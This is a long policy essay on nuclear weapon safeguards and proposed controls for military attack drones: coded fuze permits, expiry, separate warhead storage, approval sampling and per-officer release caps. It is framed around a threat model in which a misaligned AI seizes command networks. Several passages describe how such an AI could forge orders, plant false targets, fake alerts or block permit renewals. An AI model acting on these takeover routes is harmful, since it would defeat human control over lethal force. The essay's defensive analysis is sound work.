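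The Pentagon's Personnel Reliability Program checks the background, health and finances of people who work with nuclear weapons, and their supervisors keep watching them afterwards. This screening supports the two-person rule, which works only if at least one of the two people is honest and alert.

Modern warheads have sealed cores, but an owner can still keep the warhead in a guarded vault, away from the missile or aircraft that would carry it. China is thought to have stored most of its warheads this way for decades. A thief then has to break into two places, and a rogue crew needs help from people at the other site. Separate storage also makes the weapons slower to use in a war.

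### The safety standard of 1968

In January 1968 an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. The ordinary explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion. That year the Pentagon set numerical limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion:

- in normal storage and handling, about one in a billion for each weapon over its lifetime;
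- in an accident, such as a fire or a crash, about one in a million for each weapon exposed to it.

These limits apply to each weapon, so the risk for an arsenal is larger. If 18,000 weapons each just met the first limit, the chance that at least one would explode during its lifetime would be about 1 in 56,000. Thirty accidents, each involving one weapon that just met the second limit, would add a chance of about 1 in 33,000.

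Engineers cannot test enough whole weapons to confirm that an accident has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear explosion. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would require putting about three million weapons through accidents without a single nuclear explosion. Engineers instead estimate how often each barrier fails and multiply the estimates. If two strong links each fail once in a thousand accidents, both fail once in a million, but only if the failures are independent. A fire that damages both at once would make the calculation invalid, which is one reason each strong link has a different signal.

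The standard covers only accidental nuclear explosions. A weapon could meet it and still scatter plutonium, as weapons did at Thule. It also leaves out theft, rogue crews and false orders, since a weapon that explodes because someone armed it correctly has worked as designed. The standard did not make existing weapons safe either. Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, was still giving briefings about their vulnerabilities in 1974, with burned circuit boards as evidence. Unauthorised use has no comparable number, which is understandable because nobody can test a weapon against a million attempted thefts, and thieves change their methods as they learn.

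### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

The 1962 locks were for weapons in Europe. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on locks for Minuteman missiles in the United States until a feasibility study was complete.

Bruce Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer, says that until 1977 the code that unlocked the missiles was 00000000 and every crew knew it. The Pentagon denied this, telling Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman (Nextgov, *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*, 2014).

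Blair's evidence is much stronger. He quotes a 1973 technical manual, according to which the eight code switches in the launch centre would normally be set to zeros. The launch checklist included a step for turning a switch but none for entering a code. A 1978 manual added that step. More than one source also told Schlosser about the zeros. The Pentagon's statement might be literally true if it meant that no crew had ever enabled a missile for a real launch, but that would be an odd thing to tell Congress.

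Where the code was kept matters more than its digits. The Strategic Air Command's history for 1977, which Blair quotes, describes removing the code from the launch centres to end their "independent launch capability". Until then, a crew could unlock its missiles without hearing from the president. The remaining barriers were mostly human, since two people had to turn keys and another crew had to join in. Bellovin adds that the lock was on the launch system and not in the warhead, so it was not strictly a permissive action link (PAL). The all-zero code didn't surprise him, because the Pentagon worried more that a lock would fail in a war than that its own officers would misuse the missiles.

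The change in 1977 came about because the Strategic Air Command wanted fewer crews. This meant longer hours, so it decided to let one crew member sleep on duty. With only one person awake, it needed a code that neither crew member had. According to Blair, crews had been sleeping on duty all along, in breach of the two-person rule, and the Air Force had knowingly ignored it.

### Six missing warheads and fifty silent missiles

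On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded a B-52 bomber with cruise missiles that should have carried dummy warheads, but six carried nuclear warheads. The bomber stood on the airfield overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require. It flew to Louisiana the next day, and about 36 hours passed before anyone noticed the mistake.

Several people should have checked the six warheads along the way, but each could assume that someone else had. The locks and safety switches were still in place, so a nuclear explosion was extremely unlikely, but a thief would have had a day and a half before the owner started looking for the warheads.

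In October 2010 a launch crew at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles, about a ninth of America's land-based force. John Noonan, a former launch officer at the base, blamed one faulty circuit board, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In 300 shifts of 24 hours, he had seen a crew lose contact with a single missile three or four times. That experience gave no indication that 50 could drop out at once. If each missile had an independent 1 percent chance of losing contact on a given day, the chance of losing contact with all 50 on the same day would be 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but the missiles shared a part, so their failures were not independent.

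The missiles that lost contact stayed in their silos, as positive control requires. But a crew that can't communicate with its missiles also can't cancel a launch command sent by someone else, so the failure affected the ability to prevent an unauthorised launch as well as the ability to carry out an authorised one.

Blair cites a list, released under freedom-of-information law, of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. They include equipment failures, security lapses and deliberate violations of safety rules. Most were presumably minor, and a force that reports small mistakes may be safer than one that hides them.

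### What the record supports

The United States was slow to lock its nuclear weapons, and often acted only after an embarrassment. Kennedy ordered the first locks seventeen years after Hiroshima, following the committee's alarming visit to Europe. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, found that some short-range nuclear weapons still had no permissive action link (PAL), a lock that requires a code. In 1981 just over half of American nuclear weapons still had only mechanical locks, and the Navy did not finish fitting PALs until the mid-1990s. The technology was available for most of that time and cost little compared with the weapons. The armed forces delayed because they valued readiness more, and because no theft or unauthorised launch had forced them to act. An owner who waits for an incident before securing a stockpile might not be able to recover from that incident.

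The barriers worked best when one could cover for another. At Minot the guards and inspectors failed, but the physical locks were still in place. For years the code on the Minuteman force was no obstacle, but a launch still needed a second key-holder. When the Strategic Air Command relaxed its rule requiring two alert people, it strengthened the code to compensate. Before relaxing a human check because a technical one seems good enough, an owner should make sure that the technical check exists and doesn't depend on the same people or the same circuit board.

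The most useful idea was to separate having a weapon from being able to use it, which an owner could also do with drones. Truman kept the bombs' nuclear cores in the United States when other parts were sent abroad, and Kennedy had weapons fitted with locks whose codes were held elsewhere. The largest test came in 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up and left the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal in Ukraine. Russia still controlled the codes and the command system. Ukraine had missile factories and engineers and could probably have replaced both eventually, but the work would have been slow and hard to hide, which gave other governments time to negotiate. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give the weapons up.

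## Locking each weapon: arming codes, expiry and separate storage

A lock that keeps people who have a drone from using it without permission must be cheap and work without a radio link, and taking apart one captured drone must not help anyone unlock the rest. Owners can't simply copy the locks on nuclear weapons. The United States could afford to guard each of its nuclear weapons, but an army may soon own hundreds of thousands of attack drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. Junior soldiers have to launch them within minutes, the enemy often picks up crashed ones, and jamming may cut the radio link that would carry a code.

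In one respect, the lock has less to withstand than a permissive action link, which has to resist thieves with tools and plenty of time. An AI that has broken into a command network can only send messages and persuade people, so even a simple switch will stop it if no message can operate the switch and no soldier agrees to flip it.

### Storing warheads, batteries and airframes apart

The simplest precaution is to store the warheads away from the drones. A drone without a warhead can still spy on people or ram them, but it does far less damage.

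American purchasing terms would make this fairly easy. For the second round of Drone Dominance, S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026) prices the munition ($3,250) separately from the drone ($3,500 or $4,500, depending on its mission). Manufacturers must supply munitions for at least 60 percent of the drones; three-quarters of those munitions are live, and the rest are for training. Manufacturers would therefore supply at least 27,000 live munitions for the planned 60,000 drones.

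Soldiers can also fit warheads later than they used to. *Drone Dominance ‘R’ Us* (Barth, 2026) describes a family of Army warheads that snap onto almost any small drone. If fitting one took two minutes, four soldiers could arm a platoon's 20 drones in ten minutes. This would delay an AI that had forged the order to arm them by only ten minutes, but to arm 20,000 drones this way, the AI would need 4,000 soldiers in 1,000 platoons to obey. The drawback is that a stolen warhead would also fit almost any small drone.

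Storing batteries separately adds less protection, because soldiers need charged batteries for training and replacement batteries are easier to find than warheads. Nobody can quickly remove the warheads from drones in sealed launch containers, so their owner could instead take out a small part that completes each launcher's electrical circuit and keep it in a safe.

### What an ordinary fuze already does

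Once the warhead is on the drone, the remaining barrier is the *fuze*, the device that sets off the main charge at the right moment and prevents it from going off earlier. *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024), written by an Army engineer, describes how the safety rules developed. Fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and warheads were prone to exploding by accident. In the Second World War, designers began to require two independent conditions before a fuze could arm.

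That rule is now part of MIL-STD-1316, the American safety standard for fuzes. An earlier edition, reproduced by Integrated Publishing, requires at least two safety features, each able to prevent accidental arming on its own. They must respond to different physical conditions, such as a shell's acceleration in the gun and its spin in the air. At least one must normally depend on something that happens after the weapon starts to move. It must also be impossible to arm an assembled fuze by hand.

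The current edition, published in 2017, is stricter about electronics. *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012) set out the planned changes. Designers would have to isolate the safety features from the weapon's other electronic functions and use the logic that controls arming for nothing else. In many electronic fuzes, the firing energy would have to pass through at least three switches controlled by at least two separate logic devices.

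One question in an Army training quiz, *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I* (Lalbahadur, 2018), describes a weapon whose guidance processor reports to the fuze that it has measured eight seconds of launch acceleration. The quiz states that this is not a valid condition for arming, partly because the fuze has not sensed the acceleration itself. The same reasoning would apply to a drone whose flight computer runs an AI. If the fuze arms whenever the flight computer reports that the conditions for arming have been met, it adds no protection against the flight computer.

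Fuze engineers also have a useful way of treating software they can't fully analyse. Redington explains that they may assume it fails every time, provided that an independent piece of hardware stands between it and the explosive:

P(accidental arming) = P(software fails) × P(hardware fails) = 1 × P(hardware fails).

The hardware alone must then meet the safety limit, a one-in-a-million chance of arming before launch. An owner can make the same assumption about a misaligned AI without knowing what it wants or how clever it is. But that limit covers only random faults, and an AI would look for the one input that opens the switch.

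The ordinary rule also fails if an AI orders a real take-off, because the fuze senses a real flight and arms as designed. Small drones make this worse because they take off gently, so their fuzes have less to sense than an artillery shell's and may depend more on commands. *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems*, an August 2026 briefing (Ostar-Exel and Picinic, 2026), lists new American guidance for remotely controlled fuzes on armed drones and a NATO standard due for ratification that September. It also reports that work had started on the next edition of MIL-STD-1316. Adding a requirement for authorisation now would be much cheaper than refitting several hundred thousand drones later.

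There is little sign yet of such a requirement. S2MARTS's pass/fail list for the second round's qualifying event includes a wireless command link and a display showing whether the munition is safe or armed, but no arming code. Safety boards are also under pressure to decide quickly, because the defence secretary has told them to answer requests to arm small drones within 30 days.

### Adding a code to the fuze

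A coded switch would make authorisation a further condition for arming, alongside the physical ones. It could work like this:

1. Before a mission, an authorised device signs a *permit*, a short message that lists the drones' serial numbers and the times when the permit starts and ends.
2. A soldier loads the permit into each fuze by cable while the drone is on the ground.
3. A chip in the fuze checks the signature, the serial number and the time on its own clock.
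4. If they are all valid, the chip closes one switch in the firing circuit. The other switches still depend on the flight.
5. When the permit runs out, the chip opens the switch again and the fuze drains its firing energy.

The chip would contain a *public key*, a number that lets it check signatures but not create them. An enemy who took apart a captured drone would learn nothing that helped them sign permits for other drones. If every fuze held the same secret code, an enemy who captured one could unlock them all. The flight computer could pass the permit to the fuze, because any change to the permit would make the signature invalid. But the flight computer must not be able to update the chip's software, because a bad update could remove the lock.

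This switch would fit into equipment that the Army is already developing. Barth reports that the Army's electronic safe-and-arm device, HEX, detects which warhead is attached and guides the user through arming step by step in the pilot's goggles. Loading a permit could be another step. The Pentagon has also chosen a common fuze-and-warhead module for its small attack drones, according to Army Recognition's *Pentagon selects Northrop Grumman to arm 200,000 FPV attack drones by 2027*. A lock in a common module would protect many drone models, but a flaw in the lock would affect all of them.

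### Permits that limit place, time and number

A permit loaded before take-off would ease the main military problem with positive control, because the drone would already be authorised and an enemy couldn't disarm it by jamming the link. S2MARTS is interested in drones that continue their mission after losing contact, and a permit would allow that for a limited time.

Limiting where a weapon can arm is harder. A fuze can check its position by satellite navigation, but jammers are cheap. If the fuze needs the signal to arm, the enemy can disable drones by jamming it, but if the fuze can arm without the signal, an AI could get around the limit the same way. A timer gives a cruder limit without any outside signal. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour, with a permit that expires 12 minutes after take-off, can't attack anything more than 20 kilometres from its launch point.

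A fuze cannot count the other drones in the air, so the permit has to limit how many can arm. If an officer signs for 40 serial numbers, only those 40 drones can arm. Someone still has to decide who may sign permits and how many drones each person may sign for.

Fuzes already have a form of expiry. *MIL-STD-1316E*, the earlier edition of the standard, required electrical fuzes to get rid of their firing energy within 30 minutes of the end of their arming life. Janow reports that the newer edition replaces the 30 minutes with a time "as short as practical". *Electronic Fuzes Advance Modern Weapon Systems*, published by Northrop Grumman, which sells electronic fuzes, claims that an electronic fuze is completely safe again once it loses power, while a mechanical one stays armed forever. The difference matters for drones that land and wait beside a road, which might otherwise stay dangerous for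 weeks.

### The landmine precedent

States have already agreed to make one kind of weapon expire. *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of a treaty on conventional weapons, sets limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter:

- No more than 10 percent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
- Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

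*Self-deactivation* means the mine stops working because an essential part, such as a battery, has permanently run out. Of 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 could remain after 30 days and up to 10 after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the back-up may fail in at most 1 percent of mines (0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001). The same limits apply to anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand outside fenced and guarded areas.

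The protocol doesn't cover flying drones, and its time limits would be far too long for them, since an AI might need only hours. Its combination of a deadline and a maximum failure rate would work well for drones, though. A limit of one failure in 1,000 is also easy enough to test. If about 3,000 fuzes expired correctly on a test bench without one failure, the owner could be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate was below the limit.

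The protocol also shows that governments resist expiry for weapons they value. States could delay compliance for older mines by up to nine years. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires self-destruction or self-neutralisation only "to the extent feasible". Limits on the active life of those mines were among the most controversial issues when governments discussed stricter rules in 2006, according to a document from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Armies may value attack drones even more, so governments may resist expiry for them too.

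### Earlier proposals for exported arms

In 2014 the insurgent group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, along with enough American-supplied equipment for three Iraqi divisions. Zittrain (2014), a Harvard law professor, responded in the Scientific American article *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* by proposing that manufacturers build remote locks into such weapons, as Apple had recently done with the iPhone. He also mentions a foreign-policy analyst's idea of using satellite navigation to keep Stingers, which are shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, from working outside Syria, so that Syrian rebels could use them against air attacks but nobody could use them elsewhere.

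In Zittrain's own, simpler design, a tank or missile would stop working after a certain date unless it received a signed renewal from a satellite. In *Could Tech Have Stopped ISIS From Using Our Own Heavy Weapons*, a Slashdot post about the article, he compared this to proposals for mines that expire, and suggested renewing a tank about every six months. He considered giving control of the switch to the buying country, the selling country, or the UN Security Council. He expected many buyers to go elsewhere if the seller kept control.

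He took seriously the risk that a switch might fail, or that an enemy might hack it and disable the weapons of their rightful owners. He also recognized that switches might make governments more willing to export arms, which would leave everyone worse off if captors learned to bypass the switches. One reader commenting on Schneier's *Kill Switches for Weapons* (2014), a security blog post, pointed out that a jammer costing a couple of hundred dollars could defeat a location limit. Another thought that giving hackers a new way in was more dangerous than having equipment captured.

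Zittrain was worried about people who held the weapons. In an AI takeover, the owner's soldiers would still hold them, but the AI would control the messages. Expiry is therefore much better than a kill switch, because the AI could block a shutdown message, while a permit expires without one. Zittrain wanted renewals to be automatic unless someone reported a theft. An AI that controlled the renewal system could then keep its drones working indefinitely, so a person outside that system should have to approve each renewal.

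### What the locks and keys would cost

Modern Diplomacy's *The Programmable Diplomatic Kill Switch* (2017) argues that the cost objection to kill switches weakens as weapons get more expensive, from shoulder-fired missiles to large drones. Small attack drones are among the cheaper weapons, but the chips are also cheap. If a secure chip costs $50, it would add about 2 percent to the price of a $2,300 drone, the Pentagon's target price for the last round of Drone Dominance. Equipping all 150,000 drones in that round would cost $7.5 million, or the price of about 3,300 drones. The chip would add less than 1 percent to the combined price of a $3,500 drone and a $3,250 munition.

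Managing the keys would cost more. S2MARTS requires one set of ground control equipment for every 20 drones, so 150,000 drones would need 7,500 sets. The table assumes that each set includes a $1,000 device for loading permits, and that a specialist at $60 an hour spends two hours a month checking it and replacing its keys.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 150,000 × $50 | $7.5 million, once |
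| Permit loaders | 7,500 × $1,000 | $7.5 million, once |
| Specialists' time | 7,500 × 24 hours × $60 | $10.8 million a year |

The specialists' time would amount to about 90 full-time jobs, and an army at war would need more. If it lost 5 percent of its control sets each month, it would have to cancel and replace about 12 a day and make sure the 250 or so drones those sets served could still fight. A unit cut off by shelling would still need new permits, but nobody could deliver them. Giving the unit several days' permits in a sealed packet would help, but whoever captured the packet could use the unit's drones until the permits ran out.

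### The soldiers' objection

Soldiers have good reason to distrust locks. Zittrain points out that tank crews start their vehicles with a switch rather than a key, because keys are too easy to lose on a battlefield. A drone team under attack has only seconds to respond, and people could die if a weapon won't arm because its clock has failed or its permit has expired.

If locks failed rarely and independently, few missions would be lost. For example, if 80 percent of drones complete their missions and the lock opens 99 percent of the time it should, successful missions would fall from 80 in 100 to about 79. Many locks failing at once would be much worse. One wrong date in a batch of permits could ground a whole brigade's drones. Weapons have failed together before, as when 50 Minuteman missiles went offline at the same time.

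The owner could lock drones firmly in depots and on trucks, and relax the lock for units in contact with the enemy. Most of the danger to the owner comes from the drones in storage and transit, which are often near its own cities and bases, and nobody needs to fire those within seconds. The mines protocol has a similar exception that lets soldiers use certain non-expiring directional mines without a fence for up to 72 hours, if the mines are right beside the unit that laid them and the unit keeps watch.

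The exception need not unlock most of a wartime stockpile. A country that builds and uses 3 million drones a year goes through about 8,200 a day. If it holds 170,000 and unlocks three days' supply, or about 25,000, the other 145,000 stay locked. But 25,000 drones is still a large force, and an AI could fake an alert to get the owner to unlock more.

The lock can also depend on what the drone could do. S2MARTS divides its drones into a type for clearing buildings, with a range under 2 kilometres and a warhead of at least half a kilogram, and a type for strikes at 5 to 20 kilometres, with at least 2 kilograms. A drone with a 20-kilometre range can threaten 100 times the area that one with a 2-kilometre range can. One possible arrangement would be:

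| Drone | In storage and transit | With units in combat |
|---|---|---|
| Building-clearing, under 2 km | Warhead stored apart | No code |
| Strike, 5–20 km | Warhead stored apart, fuze locked | Permit for up to three days |
| Shahed type, hundreds of km | Warhead or launcher part stored apart, fuze locked | New permit for each mission |

The strictest lock is practical for long-range drones because their crews usually plan strikes hours ahead. These drones are also the most able to reach a capital from wherever they are.

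### How each lock fails

The owner needs to be able to see when a lock has stopped working, preferably without relying on the network that an AI might control.

| Lock | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Separate storage | Units keep warheads beside drones to save time, or obey a false order to fit them | Inspectors count the warheads by hand |
| Coded switch | Someone steals a signing key, or every chip has the same flaw | Fuzes hold permits that no paper record matches |
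| Mission permit | Officers sign for too many drones or too long, or the clock is wrong | Records show ever broader permits, and test drones arm after the deadline |
| Self-deactivation | The battery or stored energy lasts longer than it should | Technicians find expired drones that still work |

Separate storage is the easiest safeguard to check, but probably also the one that would lapse soonest. A stolen signing key is the most dangerous failure because every permit forged with it would look genuine. The fuze could help by keeping its own record of the permits it accepted, which a technician could read by cable, but that record would be lost if the drone were destroyed in an attack.

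An AI could also use expiry against the owner by blocking renewals, so that loyal units' permits ran out while it renewed permits for the drones it controlled. Soldiers would quickly notice that their drones wouldn't arm, but this might happen when they most needed them. Each brigade therefore needs a way to get permits without the network, such as an officer with a signing device that can issue a limited number of signatures.

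None of these locks would stop an attack if an AI supplied a false target and an authorised officer signed a genuine permit for it. The permit would at least limit which drones could be used and when.

Random tests would catch many of the other failures. Technicians could choose locked drones from every depot, fit them with dummy warheads and try to arm them without a permit. If 1 percent of the locks were stuck open, a test of 300 drones would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

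## Deciding who may release weapons, and how many at once

A lock on a fuze can check that an officer signed a permit, but not that the officer looked at the target first. Release rules have to cover that, as well as whether one officer may sign for 10,000 drones. The published rules contain a good deal about how armed forces design and test autonomous weapons, but almost nothing about how many weapons one person may launch.

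### What American policy requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force but doesn't define them. It also doesn't require a human in the loop. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in Pentagon policy.

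The directive does set some limits on an attack. An autonomous weapon must finish its attack within a period and an area that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, reads this as ruling out weapons with no limits on time or geography. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off.

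Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the forces field it. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs takes part both times. Four kinds of weapon skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected;
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at objects and a supervisor can stop them;
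- similar weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for urgent military need. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic found little transparency about the process, but concluded that the review had apparently never been used. If so, how strict it would be in practice is unknown.

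The reviewers approve a type of weapon, regardless of quantity. A substantial change to its software, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures can trigger a new review, but the listed triggers don't include buying more of them, even 100,000 instead of 100. The definition of a target doesn't limit numbers either. An operator can select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, with one decision. "Tanks" in general would be too broad, but a formation can be any size.

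The directive does not cover some of the systems that matter most for security. It does not apply to munitions that an operator guides by hand, which may exempt many FPV drones. It also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and anything that isn't a weapon system. That last exclusion probably covers the software that recommends targets, where misdirection would likely start.

### Loss of control and interference

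The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) told designers to consider "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The 2023 version refers instead to "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic criticises the change and notes that American diplomats have repeatedly objected in international meetings to the word "control". Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the new directive an inadequate response to security and other risks.

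The new wording may protect against a takeover by an AI as well as the old wording did. An AI that hijacked a drone would be interfering with it, and the directive requires anti-tamper devices and cybersecurity in proportion to the harm that interference could cause. Its definition of "failure" also includes enemy infiltration of the supply chain. An AI that misdirected weapons through an official role in choosing targets would be a different case, because it would not be an unauthorised party. The closest safeguard against this is a requirement that the relevant staff be able to audit the weapon's technology and data sources.

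It is unclear how well the Pentagon follows its own AI policies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). By February, the office that helps teach staff the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the guidelines come from a memo separate from the directive. But the directive also requires monitoring of weapons in service, to make sure they still resist interference.

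### The rules in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He wanted the military to adopt AI faster while respecting the chain of command, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). In late July, Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) still argued for updated definitions. The deadline passed on 3 September, apparently without a published replacement, so the 2023 text may still be in force.

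The lack of an announcement is weak evidence, though, because the Pentagon had already changed a related document, its doctrine on choosing targets, without telling the public. It approved the new doctrine in April, and Bloomberg later obtained a copy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries Bloomberg's report, says the doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans initiate actions in current practice. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

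Requiring a person to start every attack is much more secure than letting software start attacks while a person monitors them. If the officer responsible is asleep, confused or cut off, an attack started by software can go ahead, but one that the officer has to start will not happen.

British defence officials may take a similar step by dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets, and other NATO countries are debating whether to relax such limits, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. One British official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop".

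An international rule is at least two years away. On 21 November 2026 a conference in Geneva agreed to draw up an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, under the convention that also limits how long scattered mines stay active. A group of government experts has two years to develop it and will also recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to the Turkish news site Anews. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and 163 states had called in October for negotiations on one. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which regretted the missed opportunity, wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest.

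The Pentagon plans to buy more than 200,000 small drones by January 2028, before the experts' two years end. Any owner that wants release rules in place before its drones arrive will have to write them itself.

### Human judgment is not the same as positive control

Suppose a colonel studies a map and approves an attack by 40 autonomous drones on military vehicles in one valley over the next hour. Ten minutes after launch she learns that a ceasefire has begun, but she can't stop the attack because the enemy is jamming her radio link. The attack may well still meet the directive's requirement, since she exercised human judgment and the drones are attacking within the period and area she intended.

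Positive control is a rule about silence. To find out whether an owner has it, ask what the weapon does when no message arrives:

| Arrangement | Human judgment | If the link fails after launch |
|---|---|---|
| An operator confirms each strike | Yes | No attack |
| Drones attack unless a supervisor vetoes it | Yes, if the supervisor has time to think | The attack goes ahead |
| An officer approves a mission in advance, with limits | Yes | The attack goes ahead within the limits |
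| Software approves missions that it has planned | Doubtful | The attack goes ahead |

The directive requires any AI in a weapon to be consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles, one of which calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". But the principle doesn't specify how fast this must happen, who may do it or whether it must work under jamming. Only an *operator-supervised* weapon must, by definition, let someone step in before it does unacceptable damage, and the directive doesn't require every autonomous weapon to be operator-supervised.

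### The arithmetic of approval

Asking a person to confirm each strike becomes slow when there are many targets. The time needed is

T = n × t / m,

where n is the number of targets, t the time spent on each, and m the number of operators. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 targets take one operator 8 hours and 20 minutes, without a break. Ten operators need 50 minutes. A lorry driving at 30 kilometres an hour would be 25 kilometres away by then, so some of the first approvals would be out of date before the last ones came through.

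An army can train more operators, and a hundred of them would get through all 1,000 targets in five minutes. It is cheaper to let each operator approve a list. An officer who spends 30 seconds on each list of 50 targets gets through all 1,000 in ten minutes, at 0.6 seconds per target, and this still formally counts as human approval. Under the April doctrine, AI is expected to shorten the time between spotting a target and firing at it. This encourages approval by list, because each person who stops to think makes that time longer.

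Checking a sample is a reasonable compromise. Suppose a misaligned AI has put 10 false targets among the 1,000, and an operator who spends 30 seconds on a false target recognises it 80 percent of the time. If ten operators check 300 targets chosen at random, they need 15 minutes, and the chance that they catch at least one false target is about 94 percent (1 − 0.76¹⁰). The owner has to hold back the whole list when anyone finds a suspicious entry, because deleting that entry and launching the rest would lose most of the benefit.

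Sampling works badly if the AI needs only one false target, such as the headquarters that could order a counterattack. The same check would catch that target 24 percent of the time. Targets near the owner's own forces, capital or command posts should therefore be checked individually, however long the list is. A genuine list should contain few such targets, so this would take little time.

### How many people must agree

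The nuclear two-person rule guards against one rogue insider. Drone permits could work the same way if the chip in the fuze accepted only permits with two signatures. But this adds another person who may be dead, asleep or out of contact when a genuine order is given.

Suppose each approver has a 95 percent chance of approving a genuine order in time and a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving a false one, and that they decide independently:

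| Signatures needed | Genuine order succeeds | False order succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 95% | 10% |
| Both of two | 90% | 1% |
| Any two of three | 99% | 2.8% |
| All three of three | 86% | 0.1% |

Requiring approval from any two of three approvers is better than relying on one, because a single compromised approver cannot release weapons and a single unavailable approver cannot block their release. The owner has to staff three posts, but the arrangement does not reduce readiness, as armed forces have usually feared extra checks would.

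Requiring several people to approve a weapons release gives less protection if the same forged information can deceive all of them. If there is a 5 percent chance of that, a false order will succeed at least 5 percent of the time, however many approvals are required. Beyond two or three approvers, the owner gains more by giving them different sources of information than by adding people.

Giving approvers independent information will take deliberate effort, because armed forces are moving towards shared software. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes the Maven Smart System, a descendant of America's Project Maven, as a flagship part of NATO's intelligence and reconnaissance programme. A British officer and an American officer could both approve a strike in good faith because they saw the same wrong information. At least one approver should therefore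 use a source that the targeting AI hasn't selected or summarised.

Checking targets against even a crude outside source can help. The Pentagon opened an investigation after a strike killed an estimated 120 children at a school beside an Iranian naval base. NDTV reports that some targeting experts hope for automatic checks against public sources such as Google Maps, which would flag anomalies for a person to review. The April doctrine proposes that AI compare data from several platforms to check that they agree. This can help catch accidental errors, but if the AI making the comparison is misaligned, its result can't be trusted. Buying models from several suppliers, as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes, would let one company's model check another's, although models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes.

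### Capping what one authority can release

A cap on how many drones one officer can release limits the damage if that officer is deceived, disloyal or careless. Suppose each officer has a signing device that will release at most 20 drones a day, so an AI that fools one officer gets 20 drones. To launch the 900 drones estimated earlier for a mostly crated stockpile in one day, it would have to fool 45 officers. If each independently had a 10 percent chance of accepting a false order, the AI would have to approach about 450 officers. About 405 would refuse, and at least one of them would surely report the order. If 109,000 drones were ready in containers, the AI would have to fool nearly 5,500 officers to launch them all in one day.

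Caps at this level would still allow a very large war. A country that uses 8,200 drones a day would need 410 officers to sign for them. Larger operations could require signatures from more people of higher rank, up to political leaders for a strike by thousands of drones. Nobody, including a president, should be able to release the whole stockpile alone.

For a cap to work, each officer's device has to keep its own count, since an AI inside the command network could alter a central tally. The owner also has to limit how many devices it issues, or the combined cap will be too high to matter. If 10,000 officers could each release 20 drones a day, the army could release 200,000 a day.

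A cap on the number of drones should also depend on what they can do. Twenty small drones that can fly only 2 kilometres are a much smaller risk than 20 that can reach the capital, so the limit for long-range weapons should be lower, and might be zero for junior officers.

### Orders that need fresh consent

The first approval shouldn't cover everything that happens afterwards. An AI could get consent for a harmless mission and then change it a little at a time. The directive already requires further operator input when a weapon can't finish within its time and area. An owner could extend that idea and demand new signatures for any order that:

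- adds weapons, time or territory to a mission;
- adds a new kind of target, above all people where the first order covered only vehicles;
- sends weapons towards the owner's own territory or troops;
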